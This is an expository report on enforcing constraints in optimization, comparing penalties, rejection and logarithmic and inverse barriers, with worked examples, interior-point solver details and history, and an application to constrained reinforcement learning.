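# Barrier functions and interior-point methods for constrained optimization and safe reinforcement learning

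## Penalties, rejection and barriers: three ways to enforce a constraint

Constrained optimization is the search for the best solution that meets a set of requirements, such as the lightest beam that can carry its load or the fastest route that stays within a fuel budget. A barrier function is one way to enforce these requirements. It is a term added to the quantity being optimized, and it grows without limit as a solution nears the edge of the permitted region. Interior-point methods are algorithms built on barrier functions. Researchers have also adopted the idea in safe reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error while limiting the harm it does.

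Researchers relied on barriers in the 1960s but had dropped them almost entirely by the early 1980s, largely because they worried about numerical trouble near the solution (Forsgren, Gill and Wright, 2002, *Interior Methods for Nonlinear Optimization*). In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar announced a method for linear programming (optimizing a linear objective under linear constraints) that was 50 times faster than the standard one. A year later other researchers showed that it was formally equivalent to a classical barrier method, and barriers came back into use.

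### Terms, and a problem in one variable

The objective is the number to maximize or minimize. A constraint is a condition that a solution must meet regardless of its objective value, and the feasible set is the set of solutions that meet every constraint. Slack, written s, measures how far a solution is from breaking a constraint. It is positive inside the constraint's boundary, zero on it and negative beyond it. A solution is strictly feasible if its slack is positive on every constraint. A constraint is active if its slack is zero at the best feasible solution. The gradient of a function is the vector of its slopes with respect to each variable, so it points in the direction of fastest increase. Most large-scale optimizers follow it.

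The multiplier of a constraint, written λ, is the rate at which the best achievable objective improves as the constraint loosens. Here it measures the optimization pressure on the constraint. An inactive constraint has a multiplier of zero, because loosening it gains nothing. An active constraint usually has a positive multiplier, but Forsgren and colleagues give an exception, the problem of minimizing (x₁² + x₂²)/2 subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4 and x₂ ≥ 2. Both constraints are active at the solution (2, 2), but their multipliers are 2 and 0, because relaxing the second constraint would not change the solution.

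We can compare the methods on one small problem: maximize r·x subject to x ≤ 1, with r positive. For example, x could be the speed of a machine relative to its rated maximum, and r the profit per unit of speed. The slack is 1 − x and the gradient of the objective is r everywhere. The best feasible solution is x = 1, so the constraint is active. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.01 would add 0.01·r to the profit, so the multiplier is r.

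### Penalties: a violation at a price

A penalty is a finite charge for violating a constraint. The most common form is quadratic. For the machine, it subtracts (ρ/2)(x − 1)² from the profit whenever x exceeds 1 and nothing otherwise, where ρ sets how severe the charge is. Beyond the limit, each extra unit of speed earns r and costs ρ(x − 1), and the two balance at

x = 1 + r/ρ.

With r = 1 and ρ = 10, the machine settles at a speed of 1.1. It earns 1.1 in profit and loses 0.05 to the penalty, leaving 1.05, which is more than the 1.00 available at the limit. The violation grows with the incentive, so at r = 5 the same penalty allows a speed of 1.5. A penalty tuned for a small incentive therefore allows a predictably larger violation when the incentive rises.

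Raising ρ shrinks the violation but never removes it. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* states more generally that the quadratic penalty is not exact. Its optimum generally differs from the true constrained solution at every finite weight, and the gap closes only as the weight grows toward infinity. As the weight grows, the weight times the violation approaches the multiplier. In the machine problem the two are equal from the start (10 × 0.1 = 1 = r), so a penalized run at least provides the multiplier, which measures how much the objective would improve per unit of slack if the limit were relaxed slightly.

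Very large weights make the function steep outside the limit but leave it gentle inside, which slows gradient methods with a fixed step size. In the machine example, such a method converges only if the step size is below 2/ρ. At ρ = 10,000 and r = 1, each step inside the limit then covers less than 0.0002, so moving from x = 0 to x = 1 takes more than 5,000 steps.

A linear penalty subtracts c(x − 1) from the objective when x exceeds the limit of 1. Each extra unit of speed beyond the limit then yields a net gain of r − c, whatever the speed. If c exceeds r, the optimum is exactly x = 1; if c is smaller, the machine accelerates forever. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* states the general theorem: under standard conditions, the constrained solution is a local optimum of the penalized problem once the penalty rate exceeds the largest multiplier. This rate is hard to choose because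 the multiplier is usually unknown until the problem has been solved. If r later rises above c, the linear penalty no longer limits the speed at all, whereas with the quadratic penalty the violation would grow gradually.

The theorem's guarantee is also only local. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, use the example of minimizing cos x between 0 and π/2 subject to sin x ≤ ε. For ε = 0.5 the multiplier is about 0.58, so a linear penalty at rate 1 passes the test. But the point x = π/2, which violates the constraint by 0.5, has a penalized objective of 0.5, lower than the 0.87 at the correct solution. The correct solution is the global minimum only at rates above about 1.73.

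Ramirez and colleagues criticize a cruder practice that is common in deep learning, which is to add the constraint function itself to the training loss with a fixed coefficient, so that the penalty applies even within the limit. In the machine problem this turns the objective into (r − c)·x, so x goes to plus or minus infinity, or every speed is equally good if c = r. In the cosine example no coefficient works, since every value below 1 gives x = π/2 and every value above 1 gives x = 0. Their experiments show a milder form of this problem. They trained a classifier under the requirement that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70%, and tried 20 coefficients across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a coefficient that hit the 70%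 target.

As an alternative, they tested the Lagrangian approach, which raises the coefficient during training while the constraint is violated and lowers it while there is slack. It reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes on the same grid. It still does not prevent violations during training, because the coefficient rises only after one has occurred. For soft preferences, which have no clear threshold, Ramirez and colleagues consider a plain penalty more natural.

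### Rejection: no violation and no direction

Rejection discards any solution that violates a constraint, however good its objective value. This is equivalent to setting the objective to minus infinity outside the feasible set (plus infinity when minimizing) and leaving it unchanged inside.

Rejection can stall the search. Suppose a gradient method is at x = 0.95 and takes steps of 0.1. The gradient is r, the same as at x = 0, so it gives no sign that the limit is near. The method steps to 1.05, has that point rejected, returns to 0.95 and tries the same step again. The objective has no finite value or slope at the rejected point, so the only information gained is that the point was rejected. The search makes progress again only if a separate rule shortens the step. Forsgren and colleagues call such an objective "effectively impossible to minimize".

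Rejection works better with searches that need no gradient. Suppose the machine's operator tries random changes of up to 0.1 up or down and keeps only those that are both feasible and better. The speed rises toward 1, ever more slowly. At a slack of 0.01, about one trial in 20 succeeds; at 0.001, about one in 200 does. Nothing in the procedure favors stopping early, so a long search ends very close to the boundary, where a small error in measuring x can cause a violation.

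With more than one variable, the search can also stall at a point that isn't optimal. Chotard, Auger and Hansen (2015), in *Markov Chain Analysis of Cumulative Step-size Adaptation on a Linear Constrained Problem*, analyzed an evolution strategy, which samples several random candidates around the current point and moves to the best. The objective and the single constraint were both linear, and the algorithm redrew any infeasible candidate until it got a feasible one. The gradients of the objective and constraint were at an angle, so the search could always improve by moving along the boundary. With a fixed step size, it did so at a steady average speed. When the algorithm adapted its step size, the result depended on the dimension, the angle, the number of candidates and a damping setting. Under unfavorable combinations, the steps shrank geometrically and the search stalled, even though the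 objective could still be improved without limit. The proof covers a simplified version of the adaptation rule, though earlier work on approximate models had suggested the same result.

In evolutionary computation, which breeds populations of candidate solutions, rejection is called the "death penalty". Michalewicz, in *The Significance of the Evaluation Function in Evolutionary Algorithms*, notes that it is simple because infeasible candidates don't have to be scored or repaired. He expects it to work reasonably well when the feasible set is convex (without dents or gaps) and fills a fair share of the search space. It does badly when feasible solutions are rare, and *Real Evaluations Tractability using Continuous Goal-Directed Actions in Smart City Applications* (2024) notes that it fails outright if every candidate in a round is infeasible. Giving all infeasible points the same terrible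 score instead of deleting them does not help much, because a candidate just outside the feasible set then looks no better than one far from it. *A novel metaheuristic method for solving constrained engineering optimization problems* (2017) describes the resulting infeasible region as a plateau.

### Barriers: a cost that rises before the limit

A barrier starts to act while the solution is still feasible. The logarithmic barrier adds −μ·log(s) to an objective that is to be minimized, where s is the slack and the barrier weight μ is a positive number. Maximizing profit is the same as minimizing its negative, so the machine problem becomes

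minimize −r·x − μ·log(1 − x).

The added logarithmic term goes to infinity as x approaches 1. It has a slope everywhere inside the limit, and the slope steepens near the limit, so a gradient method is pushed back more strongly as x gets closer. The minimum lies strictly inside the limit, at x = 1 − μ/r. The textbook chapter *Interior-point methods* presents the logarithm as a smooth approximation of rejection's jump from zero to infinity, and the approximation improves as μ shrinks. With several constraints, each contributes its own logarithm.

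Frisch used the logarithmic barrier in 1955. The main historical alternative is the inverse barrier, μ/s, which Carroll described in 1961. The following values are for μ = 1, and "push" means the slope that drives the solution away from the limit.

| Slack s | Logarithmic barrier, −log s | Its push, 1/s | Inverse barrier, 1/s | Its push, 1/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
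| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The logarithmic barrier approaches infinity slowly, and at a slack of one millionth it is still under 14. Its slope keeps the solution off the boundary, growing tenfold each time the slack falls tenfold. The inverse barrier is steeper near the boundary, and it is always positive. The logarithmic barrier turns negative once the slack exceeds 1, which can cause trouble when the feasible set is unbounded. Forsgren and colleagues cite an example from Powell in which the barrier term keeps falling as x grows and eventually outweighs the objective, although the original problem has a solution.

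The logarithmic barrier has two practical advantages over the inverse barrier. Changing the units of the slack only adds a constant to the logarithm, so its gradient with respect to x stays the same, whereas the inverse barrier becomes stronger or weaker. The logarithm is also undefined for negative slack, so a step that crosses the limit produces an obvious error. The inverse barrier instead returns a large negative number, so a minimizer can accept the step as an improvement. The logarithm is by far the more common choice today, partly because of its link to Karmarkar's method.

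Unlike penalties and rejection, a barrier requires a strictly feasible starting point and a feasible set with a nonempty interior. A penalty method can start anywhere and move into the feasible set. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, calls the need for a feasible starting point the main drawback of interior methods, because in many applications finding any feasible solution is itself computationally intractable. A barrier also cannot directly enforce an exact equality such as x = 1, because the set of points that satisfy it has no interior.

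A barrier's second requirement is that the slack, the room left before the constraint is violated, can be measured at every feasible point the search visits. A pass/fail test is enough for rejection but does not measure slack, and a penalty needs only the size of a violation after one occurs. If an estimate overstates the slack, the barrier pushes too weakly near the boundary, where the push matters.

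### Constraints on a policy

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state of an environment. The environment gives a reward after each action, and the expected return is the average total reward a policy collects. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, the cost, which measures harm. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) traces this formulation to Altman's 1999 work. The task is to maximize expected return while keeping expected total cost at or below a cost limit. The slack is the limit minus the expected total cost.

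Because the limit applies to an average, a policy that incurs no cost in half its episodes and twice the limit in the other half is feasible. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) stresses that the limit and the cost total must share one scale. Many algorithms discount later costs, multiplying each by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay, while many benchmark tasks state the limit as a plain sum over an episode. A cost of 1 at each of 1,000 steps sums to 1,000 undiscounted but only about 100 with a discount factor of 0.99, so comparing a discounted total with an undiscounted limit can loosen the limit tenfold.

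### Two uses of the word "barrier"

The barriers described so far are functions of the quantities an optimizer chooses, such as a speed setting or the parameters of a policy. Control engineers use the same word for a function of a moving system's state, such as the distance between a car and the one ahead. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) explains that the field borrowed the term from optimization, but the mathematical object is different. The control barrier functions covered later in this report are zero on the boundary of the safe set, where a logarithmic barrier is infinite, and they work by limiting how fast the system may approach that boundary. *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023) likewise points out that barrier certificates, an earlier tool for verifying such systems, need not have the properties of a classical barrier.

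The sign convention varies even within control. The function is usually positive inside the safe set, but *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) makes it negative there and reverses the inequalities to match. The two meanings of "barrier" differ more in practice than in notation, because a barrier can keep a policy's expected cost within its limit throughout training while the car still leaves its safe set on a particular drive.

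## Running a logarithmic barrier when the constraints are known formulas

Running a barrier is routine when every constraint is a formula that a computer can evaluate and differentiate exactly, as in scheduling or structural design. For a problem with m inequality constraints, the standard procedure is:

1. Find a strictly feasible starting point (phase I).
2. Choose a starting barrier weight μ.
3. From the current point, minimize the objective plus the barrier by Newton's method.
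4. Stop if m·μ is smaller than the loss in the objective that you can tolerate.
5. Otherwise divide μ by a fixed factor, such as 10, and return to step 3.

In principle, a single minimization at the final, tiny μ would work, but *Interior-point methods* notes that people rarely if ever do this. Newton's method relies on local curvature, and the barrier's curvature changes so fast near the boundary that the method progresses slowly from a distant starting point. Lowering μ in stages starts each minimization close to its solution.

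### The central path of a small linear program

Suppose a workshop divides one day of machine time between two products. A full day spent on the first earns 2, and a full day on the second earns 1. With shares x and y of the day, the task is to

maximize 2x + y subject to x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 1.

The best plan is x = 1 and y = 0, with a profit of 2. The three slacks are x, y and the idle time s = 1 − x − y, so the barrier problem is

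minimize −2x − y − μ·(log x + log y + log s).

Write λ for μ/s. Setting the slopes in x and y to zero gives x = μ/(λ − 2) and y = μ/(λ − 1), and by definition s = μ/λ. The three shares add up to 1, so

μ·(1/(λ − 2) + 1/(λ − 1) + 1/λ) = 1.

For each μ this equation has exactly one solution above 2, which fixes the whole plan.

| μ | x | y | Idle time s | Profit | Loss against 2 | Bound, 3μ | μ/s |
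|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.452 | 0.311 | 0.237 | 1.214 | 0.786 | 3 | 4.214 |
| 0.1 | 0.863 | 0.090 | 0.047 | 1.816 | 0.184 | 0.3 | 2.116 |
| 0.01 | 0.985 | 0.0099 | 0.0050 | 1.980 | 0.020 | 0.03 | 2.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.9985 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 1.998 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 2.001 |

When μ is very large, the profit hardly matters, and the solution is near x = y = s = 1/3, well away from all three limits. As μ falls, the solution moves along a smooth curve toward the corner (1, 0). This curve of barrier minimizers for all positive μ is called the central path.

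The barrier also yields an estimate of every multiplier. At a barrier minimizer, the constraint gradients, each weighted by its μ/sᵢ, balance the gradient of the objective. The conditions for a solution of the original problem have the same form, with the multiplier λᵢ in place of μ/sᵢ, so μ/sᵢ estimates λᵢ with no extra work. In the workshop, the estimate for the time limit falls from 4.214 to 2.001. The true value is 2, because extra machine time would go to the first product. For y ≥ 0 the estimate approaches 1, and for the inactive constraint x ≥ 0 it approaches zero. Rearranging λᵢ = μ/sᵢ as sᵢ = μ/λᵢ gives the margin that the barrier leaves, which the next section covers.

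If the problem is convex (a bowl-shaped objective over a feasible set without dents), these estimates also limit how far the objective at the barrier minimizer can be above its minimum. Subtracting λᵢ times the slack for each constraint from the objective, with each λᵢ fixed at its value μ/sᵢ at the barrier minimizer, gives a function with zero slope at that point. By convexity, the function is lowest there. Its value there is the objective minus m·μ, since each of the m products λᵢ·sᵢ equals μ. At any other feasible point, it is no higher than the objective, because the slacks and the λᵢ are not negative. The objective at the barrier minimizer is therefore at most m·μ higher than at any other feasible point.

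In the workshop example, the actual loss is smaller than the bound and approaches 2μ, because only two of the three constraints are active at the solution. The bound strictly holds only at an exact minimizer. If Newton's method stops slightly early, the multiplier estimates need a small correction before they can be used to certify a bound. The argument also requires convexity, because without it a point of zero slope need not be the lowest. In a nonconvex problem, the procedure finds a local optimum at best, and m·μ does not limit how much better a solution elsewhere could be.

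### Phase I and the choice of μ

Phase I finds the starting point by solving another optimization problem. It adds one variable v, requires every slack to be at least −v, and minimizes v. Any point satisfies the new constraints if v is large enough, so the barrier method can solve this problem starting from any point. Once v drops below zero, every original slack is positive and phase I can stop. If the smallest possible v is positive, no point satisfies all the original constraints.

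*Interior-point methods* includes a test on 50 linear inequalities in 20 variables. Phase I found a starting point in about 25 to 30 Newton steps when the feasible set had ample room, and took about 35 steps to prove that no feasible point existed when the constraints clearly conflicted. The number of steps rose as the feasible set shrank toward being empty. If a feasible set exists but has no interior, phase I never finishes.

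One variant minimizes the sum of the violations instead of the largest one. On 100 contradictory inequalities, minimizing the largest violation gave a point that satisfied 39 of them, while minimizing the sum gave one that satisfied 79. The second point is more helpful for finding the few inequalities that cause the conflict.

The textbook recommends choosing the starting μ so that m·μ is about as large as the estimated gap between the starting objective and the best one. A larger μ wastes rounds, and a much smaller one makes the first minimization slow. The factor used to reduce μ matters little. The textbook tests this on a linear program with 50 variables and 100 constraints, reducing m·μ from 100 to one millionth. Dividing μ by 2 each time took 27 rounds of two or three Newton steps, while dividing by 150 took far fewer rounds of about seven steps. Factors of 50 and 150 both took 35 to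 40 steps in total, and factors from 10 to 20 generally work well.

### Keeping a step inside the boundary

Newton's method fits a quadratic to the barrier objective at the current point and moves to the quadratic's minimum. The quadratic is finite everywhere, so its minimum can lie outside the feasible set, even though the minimum of the barrier objective cannot.

The machine problem from the previous section shows when this happens. There the profit is r per unit of speed, the limit is 1, and the barrier minimizer has a slack of μ/r. Let u be the current slack divided by this target. A full Newton step changes u to u·(2 − u), which equals 1 − (1 − u)². Each full step squares the relative error, so a slack that is 10% off is 1% off after one step and 0.01% off after two. But if u exceeds 2, the new slack is negative. With r = 1, suppose the machine has settled at a slack of 1 for μ = 1,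 and μ then falls to 0.1. The slack is now ten times its target, and a full step changes it to −8, which means a speed of 9.

Two safeguards prevent this, and many solvers combine them. A backtracking line search halves the step until every slack is positive and the barrier objective has fallen enough. In the example, four halvings leave the machine with a slack of 0.44. The fraction-to-the-boundary rule instead calculates the longest step that uses at most a set share of any slack, commonly around 99%. Here it allows 11% of the full step, which leaves a slack of 0.01. This is closer to the limit than the target of 0.1 but still inside it, and later steps move the machine back toward the target.

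For linear constraints, the rule is exact because the slack changes in proportion to the step. For curved constraints, the solver has to evaluate the true slack at the new point. Both safeguards check only where a step ends, so if the feasible set has dents or gaps, a step can cross an infeasible region undetected and land on the other side.

### Primal-dual steps

Shortening a bad step keeps it feasible but does not improve its direction. Primal-dual methods improve the direction by treating the multipliers as unknowns alongside x, instead of deriving them from the slacks afterwards. They apply Newton's method to two sets of equations. In the first, the objective's gradient equals the sum of the slacks' gradients, each weighted by its multiplier. In the second, sᵢ·λᵢ = μ for every constraint.

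For the machine, the equations are λ = r and s·λ = μ. If we start again from a slack of 1 with r = 1 and λ = 1, and lower μ to 0.1, the Newton step leaves λ at 1 and takes the slack to 0.1, the exact answer. The ordinary barrier step from the same point took the slack to −8. The steps differ because Newton's method replaces each equation with a straight-line approximation, which is poor for μ/s near the boundary but good for s·λ. Larger problems rarely take just one step, but primal-dual methods keep much of this advantage, and Forsgren and colleagues report a general opinion that they are the most promising kind of interior-point method.

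Most interior-point software for linear programming uses Mehrotra's version, according to Stephen Wright's *Recent Developments in Interior-Point Methods*. It first computes a trial step aimed directly at μ = 0. If that step makes good progress, the method lowers μ sharply. Otherwise, it takes a more cautious step back toward the central path. It must still limit the step length to keep all slacks and multipliers positive.

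Interior-point methods make poor use of a good initial guess. The solution to a previous problem usually lies on the boundary of the feasible set, where a barrier method cannot start. The simplex method, an older algorithm that moves from corner to corner of the feasible set, can start there, so it may work better for a long series of nearly identical problems.

### Why the step count grows like the square root of m

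Nesterov and Nemirovskii's theory of self-concordance explains why a logarithmic barrier does not need ever more Newton steps as μ shrinks, even though it curves more and more steeply. A convex function is self-concordant if, along every line, the absolute value of its third derivative is at most twice the 3/2 power of its second derivative. For −log s, the second derivative is 1/s² and the third is −2/s³, so −log s meets the condition with equality.

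The condition limits how fast the curvature can change relative to the curvature itself. For a single logarithm, the natural measure of a step is its length divided by the slack. A step shorter than 1 in this measure cannot reach the boundary, and the curvature along it changes by a limited factor. A slack of 0.001 is therefore no harder to handle than a slack of 1, since the only difference is that all distances are a thousand times smaller.

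Each round divides μ by a factor κ. At the old minimizer, the new barrier objective (divided by the new μ) exceeds its minimum by at most m·(κ − 1 − log κ). For self-concordant functions, the number of Newton steps is at most a constant times this excess, plus about 6. Choosing κ = 1 + 1/√m keeps the excess below 1/2, so the bound on steps per round doesn't depend on m. At most √m rounds are enough to halve m·μ, so the total number of Newton steps is at most proportional to √m times the number of halvings required.

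Nobody uses a factor this small in practice. With 100 constraints, κ would be 1.1, and dividing m·μ by 100 million would take over 190 rounds. The test above needed 35 to 40 Newton steps in all. Measured step counts also grow much more slowly than √m. In the textbook's trial of 2,000 random linear programs, the average rose only from about 21 to 27 steps as the problems became 100 times larger. Stephen Wright concludes that worst-case estimates for linear programming have no useful relationship to practical behavior.

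Allamigeon, Benchimol and colleagues (2017), in *Log-barrier interior point methods are not strongly polynomial*, constructed linear programs with 2r variables and 3r + 1 constraints whose central paths are so long and winding that the number of iterations grows exponentially with r. These examples do not contradict the √m bound, because their coefficients have exponentially many digits and so require exponentially many halvings. Allamigeon, Gaubert and Vandame (2022), in *No self-concordant barrier interior point method is strongly polynomial*, extended the result to every self-concordant barrier. The result does not apply to other approaches. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming in November 2026, meaning one whose number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in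 how many numbers the problem contains, regardless of how many digits they have.

### Abandonment, revival and ill-conditioning

Frisch's 1955 memorandum on the logarithmic barrier went unpublished. Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick developed the idea into a full theory, with proofs of convergence, in a 1968 book. *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?* (Shanno, 2012) credits them with the invention. Their program, SUMT, was less successful than the theory. It had no good rule for lowering μ and required a feasible starting point, and the computers of the time had too little memory to solve large systems of equations directly.

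Ill-conditioning drove researchers away from barriers during the 1970s. In the late 1960s, Lootsma and Murray independently showed that the barrier's curvature becomes extremely uneven near the solution. An active constraint with multiplier λ has a slack s of about μ/λ, so the curvature across its boundary is μ/s², or about λ²/μ. At λ = 1 and μ = 10⁻⁶, this curvature is about a million, while the curvature along the boundary may be around 1. In general, a linear system with such a ratio can turn tiny rounding errors into large errors in its solution.

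Interest in barrier methods revived with the proof that Karmarkar's method was a special case of the logarithmic barrier method for certain choices of μ. Margaret Wright presented the proof at a conference in Boston in 1985, and she and her co-authors published it in 1986. AT&T, which owned Karmarkar's employer, Bell Labs, obtained a patent on his method in 1988 and told Shanno's group that the patent covered all interior-point methods. The group later helped write a commercial solver that was called a "barrier" code, a term the patent did not cover.

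Forsgren and colleagues conclude that the long-feared ill-conditioning is harmless under conditions that almost always hold in practice, and that classical barrier methods are inefficient for other reasons, such as the poor step after each cut in μ. A small example shows why uneven curvature can be harmless. The coefficients in the equations 1,000,000·p = 1 and q = 1 differ by a factor of a million, but a computer solves the equations accurately because the large coefficient affects only p. Near a solution, the barrier's equations have a similar structure, with the large numbers confined to directions that cross active constraints.

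Solvers usually rely on Cholesky factorization, a fast way of solving linear systems that requires certain intermediate numbers to be positive. Late in a run, rounding can still make these numbers negative, which breaks the factorization. Stephen Wright notes that simple patches usually still yield a usable step.

This reassurance applies to Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature. Plain gradient descent doesn't do this, so on the machine problem it is stable near the solution only with a step size below 2μ/r², which is 0.000002 when μ = 10⁻⁶ and r = 1. A small barrier weight therefore slows gradient descent in the same way as a severe penalty.

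### Starting outside the feasible set

Because a feasible start can be hard to find, modern solvers usually skip phase I. They give each constraint a slack variable w, apply the barrier to w, and add an equation requiring w to equal the constraint's true slack. A run can then start from any x and any positive w, even if they don't satisfy the equation, and the solver works toward feasibility and optimality together.

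In these infeasible-start methods, "interior" means only that the variables w stay positive throughout. The true slacks can be negative until near the end. Benson, Shanno and Vanderbei (2000) state in *Interior-Point Methods for Nonconvex Nonlinear Programming* that their solver LOQO reaches feasibility only as it approaches an optimal solution. Someone who tries each iterate on real equipment, or who may have to stop a run early, needs a feasible start and a method that keeps the true slacks positive.

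Speed depends on how much room the constraints leave. In the textbook's test on 50 inequalities, an infeasible-start method took fewer than 20 steps when there was ample room, while phase I took about 30. When the feasible set was barely nonempty, the infeasible-start method took several thousand steps and phase I took about 40. If no feasible point exists, phase I proves it, whereas the infeasible-start method fails to converge.

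Infeasible-start methods can also stall on nonconvex problems. Wächter and Biegler demonstrated this in *Failure of Global Convergence for a Class of Interior Point Methods* (2000) with a small example, one version of which is to minimize x subject to x² ≥ 1 and x ≥ 1. The solution is x = 1. If the solver starts at x = −2, it meets the first constraint with a slack of 3 but violates the second by 3. To repair the second constraint, a Newton step has to raise x by at least 3. Near x = −2, however, x² falls by about 4 for every unit x rises. The straight-line approximation therefore takes the first slack variable from 3 to −9 or lower, and the solver has to cut the step to less than a quarter of its length. Later steps are cut for the same reason and become tiny.

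When Benson and colleagues ran this problem on an earlier version of LOQO, it got stuck at x = −1.127 after 10 iterations, with the second constraint still violated by more than 2. Wächter and Biegler proved that such runs can end at infeasible points where a small move would still reduce the violation. The failure can be recognized by step lengths that collapse while the violation stays large, and by slack variables that no longer match the true slacks. At x = −1.127, the first constraint has a true slack of 0.27, but both slack variables were below 10⁻⁹.

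Benson and colleagues proved that the search direction points back inside if the constraints whose slack variables have reached zero have independent gradients and positive multipliers. The example fails the independence condition, since two constraints on a single variable cannot have independent gradients. Their remedy is to raise any slack variable that becomes suspiciously small to an average of the others. With this change, LOQO solved the problem in 21 iterations. A feasible start also avoids the trap. From x = 2, both true slacks are positive and the barrier problem is convex.

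How fast the violation shrinks also matters. Haeser, Hinder and Ye (2017), in *On the behavior of Lagrange multipliers*, proved that reducing it at the same rate as μ keeps the multiplier estimates bounded, as long as the point the run approaches has a valid multiplier.

### Barriers that allow some violation

Another way to handle points outside the feasible set is to change the barrier so that it is finite there. One option, which Benson and colleagues describe but did not test, is to replace −μ·log(s) with −μ·log(1 + s/μ). The barrier then becomes infinite at a slack of −μ instead of zero, so an iterate can briefly cross the limit and return.

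Relaxed logarithmic barriers remove the infinite value altogether. Hauser and Saccon introduced them for optimizing trajectories, and Feller and Ebenbauer developed them for model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly solves a planning problem as the system moves. Such a controller needs an answer even when a disturbance has already pushed the system past a limit. The relaxed barrier equals −log s as long as the slack is above a threshold δ. Below δ it continues as a polynomial, usually the quadratic

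½·[((s − 2δ)/δ)² − 1] − log δ,

which matches the logarithm's value, slope and curvature at s = δ. It is smooth, convex and defined for every slack, positive or negative.

With a relaxed barrier, a strong enough incentive can push the solution over the limit. The quadratic's push at zero slack is 2μ/δ, so the machine exceeds its limit whenever r is larger than that. With μ = δ = 0.01, the threshold is r = 2. At r = 1, the relaxed and ordinary barriers both give a slack of 0.01. At r = 5, the ordinary barrier still leaves a slack of 0.002, but the relaxed barrier settles at −0.03, a speed 3% over the limit. Past its threshold, a relaxed barrier is a quadratic penalty. A smaller δ makes it stricter, but anyone relying on it to prevent violations needs an upper bound on the multiplier.

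Some methods called barriers do not use a logarithm. Direct search optimizes functions that have no usable gradient, such as the output of a long simulation, by comparing values at trial points around the best one so far. The "extreme barrier" in Audet and Dennis's direct-search algorithms rejects trial points that violate the constraints, but it does not keep accepted points away from the boundary.

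Their later "progressive barrier" measures the total violation of each trial point and rejects only points above a ceiling, which it lowers as the search proceeds. The search keeps two current points, the best feasible one and a promising infeasible one below the ceiling, and explores around both. It can therefore start outside the feasible set or approach a good solution from the infeasible side. This works for constraints, such as a budget, where a trial point that violates them still produces a meaningful result. If a violation crashes the simulation, it can't be measured, so the extreme barrier is the only choice. A later section covers the recovery step, which methods for training policies use to return to the feasible set after a violation.

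## How close to the boundary the solution settles

A barrier leaves each constraint a slack of s = μ/λ, so the margin shrinks as the optimization pressure λ grows. The danger is boundary-hugging, where the solution settles at or very near the edge of the feasible set and small errors become violations.

In the machine problem, maximize r·x subject to x ≤ 1, a logarithmic barrier leaves a margin of μ/r below the limit. With μ = 0.1 and r = 1, the machine settles at a speed of 0.9, a margin of 0.1. If the profit per unit of speed rises to r = 10, the speed rises to 0.99 and the margin falls to 0.01. The profit given up is r times the margin, which equals μ for any positive r, so it is 0.1 in both cases.

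*Interior-point methods* describes this as a balance of forces on a particle. The objective pulls the particle toward the boundary, and each linear constraint pushes back with a force inversely proportional to the particle's distance from it. If the pull becomes ten times stronger, the particle comes to rest at a tenth of its previous distance from the boundary.

The relation s = μ/λ holds for each constraint separately, so slacks can differ within a single solution. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) uses this relation to define the central path. Forsgren and colleagues give the example of minimizing (x₁² + x₂²)/2 subject to 1.25x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4 and x₂ ≥ 2, where the multipliers are 1.28 and 0.72. At μ = 0.01 the slacks are about 0.008 and 0.014, so the constraint with the larger multiplier has the smaller slack.

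λ here is the barrier's estimate of the multiplier, so the margin can differ from what the true multiplier suggests, most of all when an active constraint has a true multiplier of zero. In the problem of minimizing x²/2 subject to x ≥ 0, the objective's slope shrinks as x falls toward 0, and the barrier minimizer is at √μ. At μ = 0.01 the margin is 0.1, ten times the margin that a multiplier of 1 would give.

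### Barriers with other shapes

For any barrier, the solution settles where the barrier's push away from the boundary equals the objective's pressure r toward it. The inverse barrier μ/s, where s is the distance to the boundary, has a push of μ/s², so the solution settles at a margin of √(μ/r). If r rises a hundredfold, this margin shrinks to a tenth of its size, while the logarithmic barrier's margin, μ/r, shrinks to a hundredth.

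The table compares both barriers at μ = 0.1 with constraint tightening, which here means lowering the limit on x from 1 to 0.9 and running the machine at x = 0.9. "Loss" is the profit given up compared with running at x = 1.

| r | Logarithmic: margin | Loss | Inverse: margin | Loss | Tightened: margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
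| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 10 |

With a steeper barrier, the margin shrinks more slowly as the pressure toward the boundary grows. With μ/s³, for example, the margin is inversely proportional to the fourth root of r. But no barrier that becomes infinite only at the boundary can guarantee a minimum margin by itself. Its push at any positive slack d is finite, and if the pressure exceeds that push, the solution settles closer to the boundary than d.

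### What happens as μ goes to zero

An interior-point solver stays inside the feasible region as it runs, but it lowers μ until the loss is negligible, and by then its margin from any active constraint is negligible too. Forsgren and colleagues prove that the distance between the barrier minimizer and the true solution shrinks in proportion to μ if every active constraint has a positive multiplier and some standard conditions hold. A solver that handles 100 constraints and stops when m·μ reaches 10⁻⁸ ends with μ = 10⁻¹⁰. A constraint with a multiplier of 1 then has a slack of 10⁻¹⁰, which is too small to protect against any realistic error.

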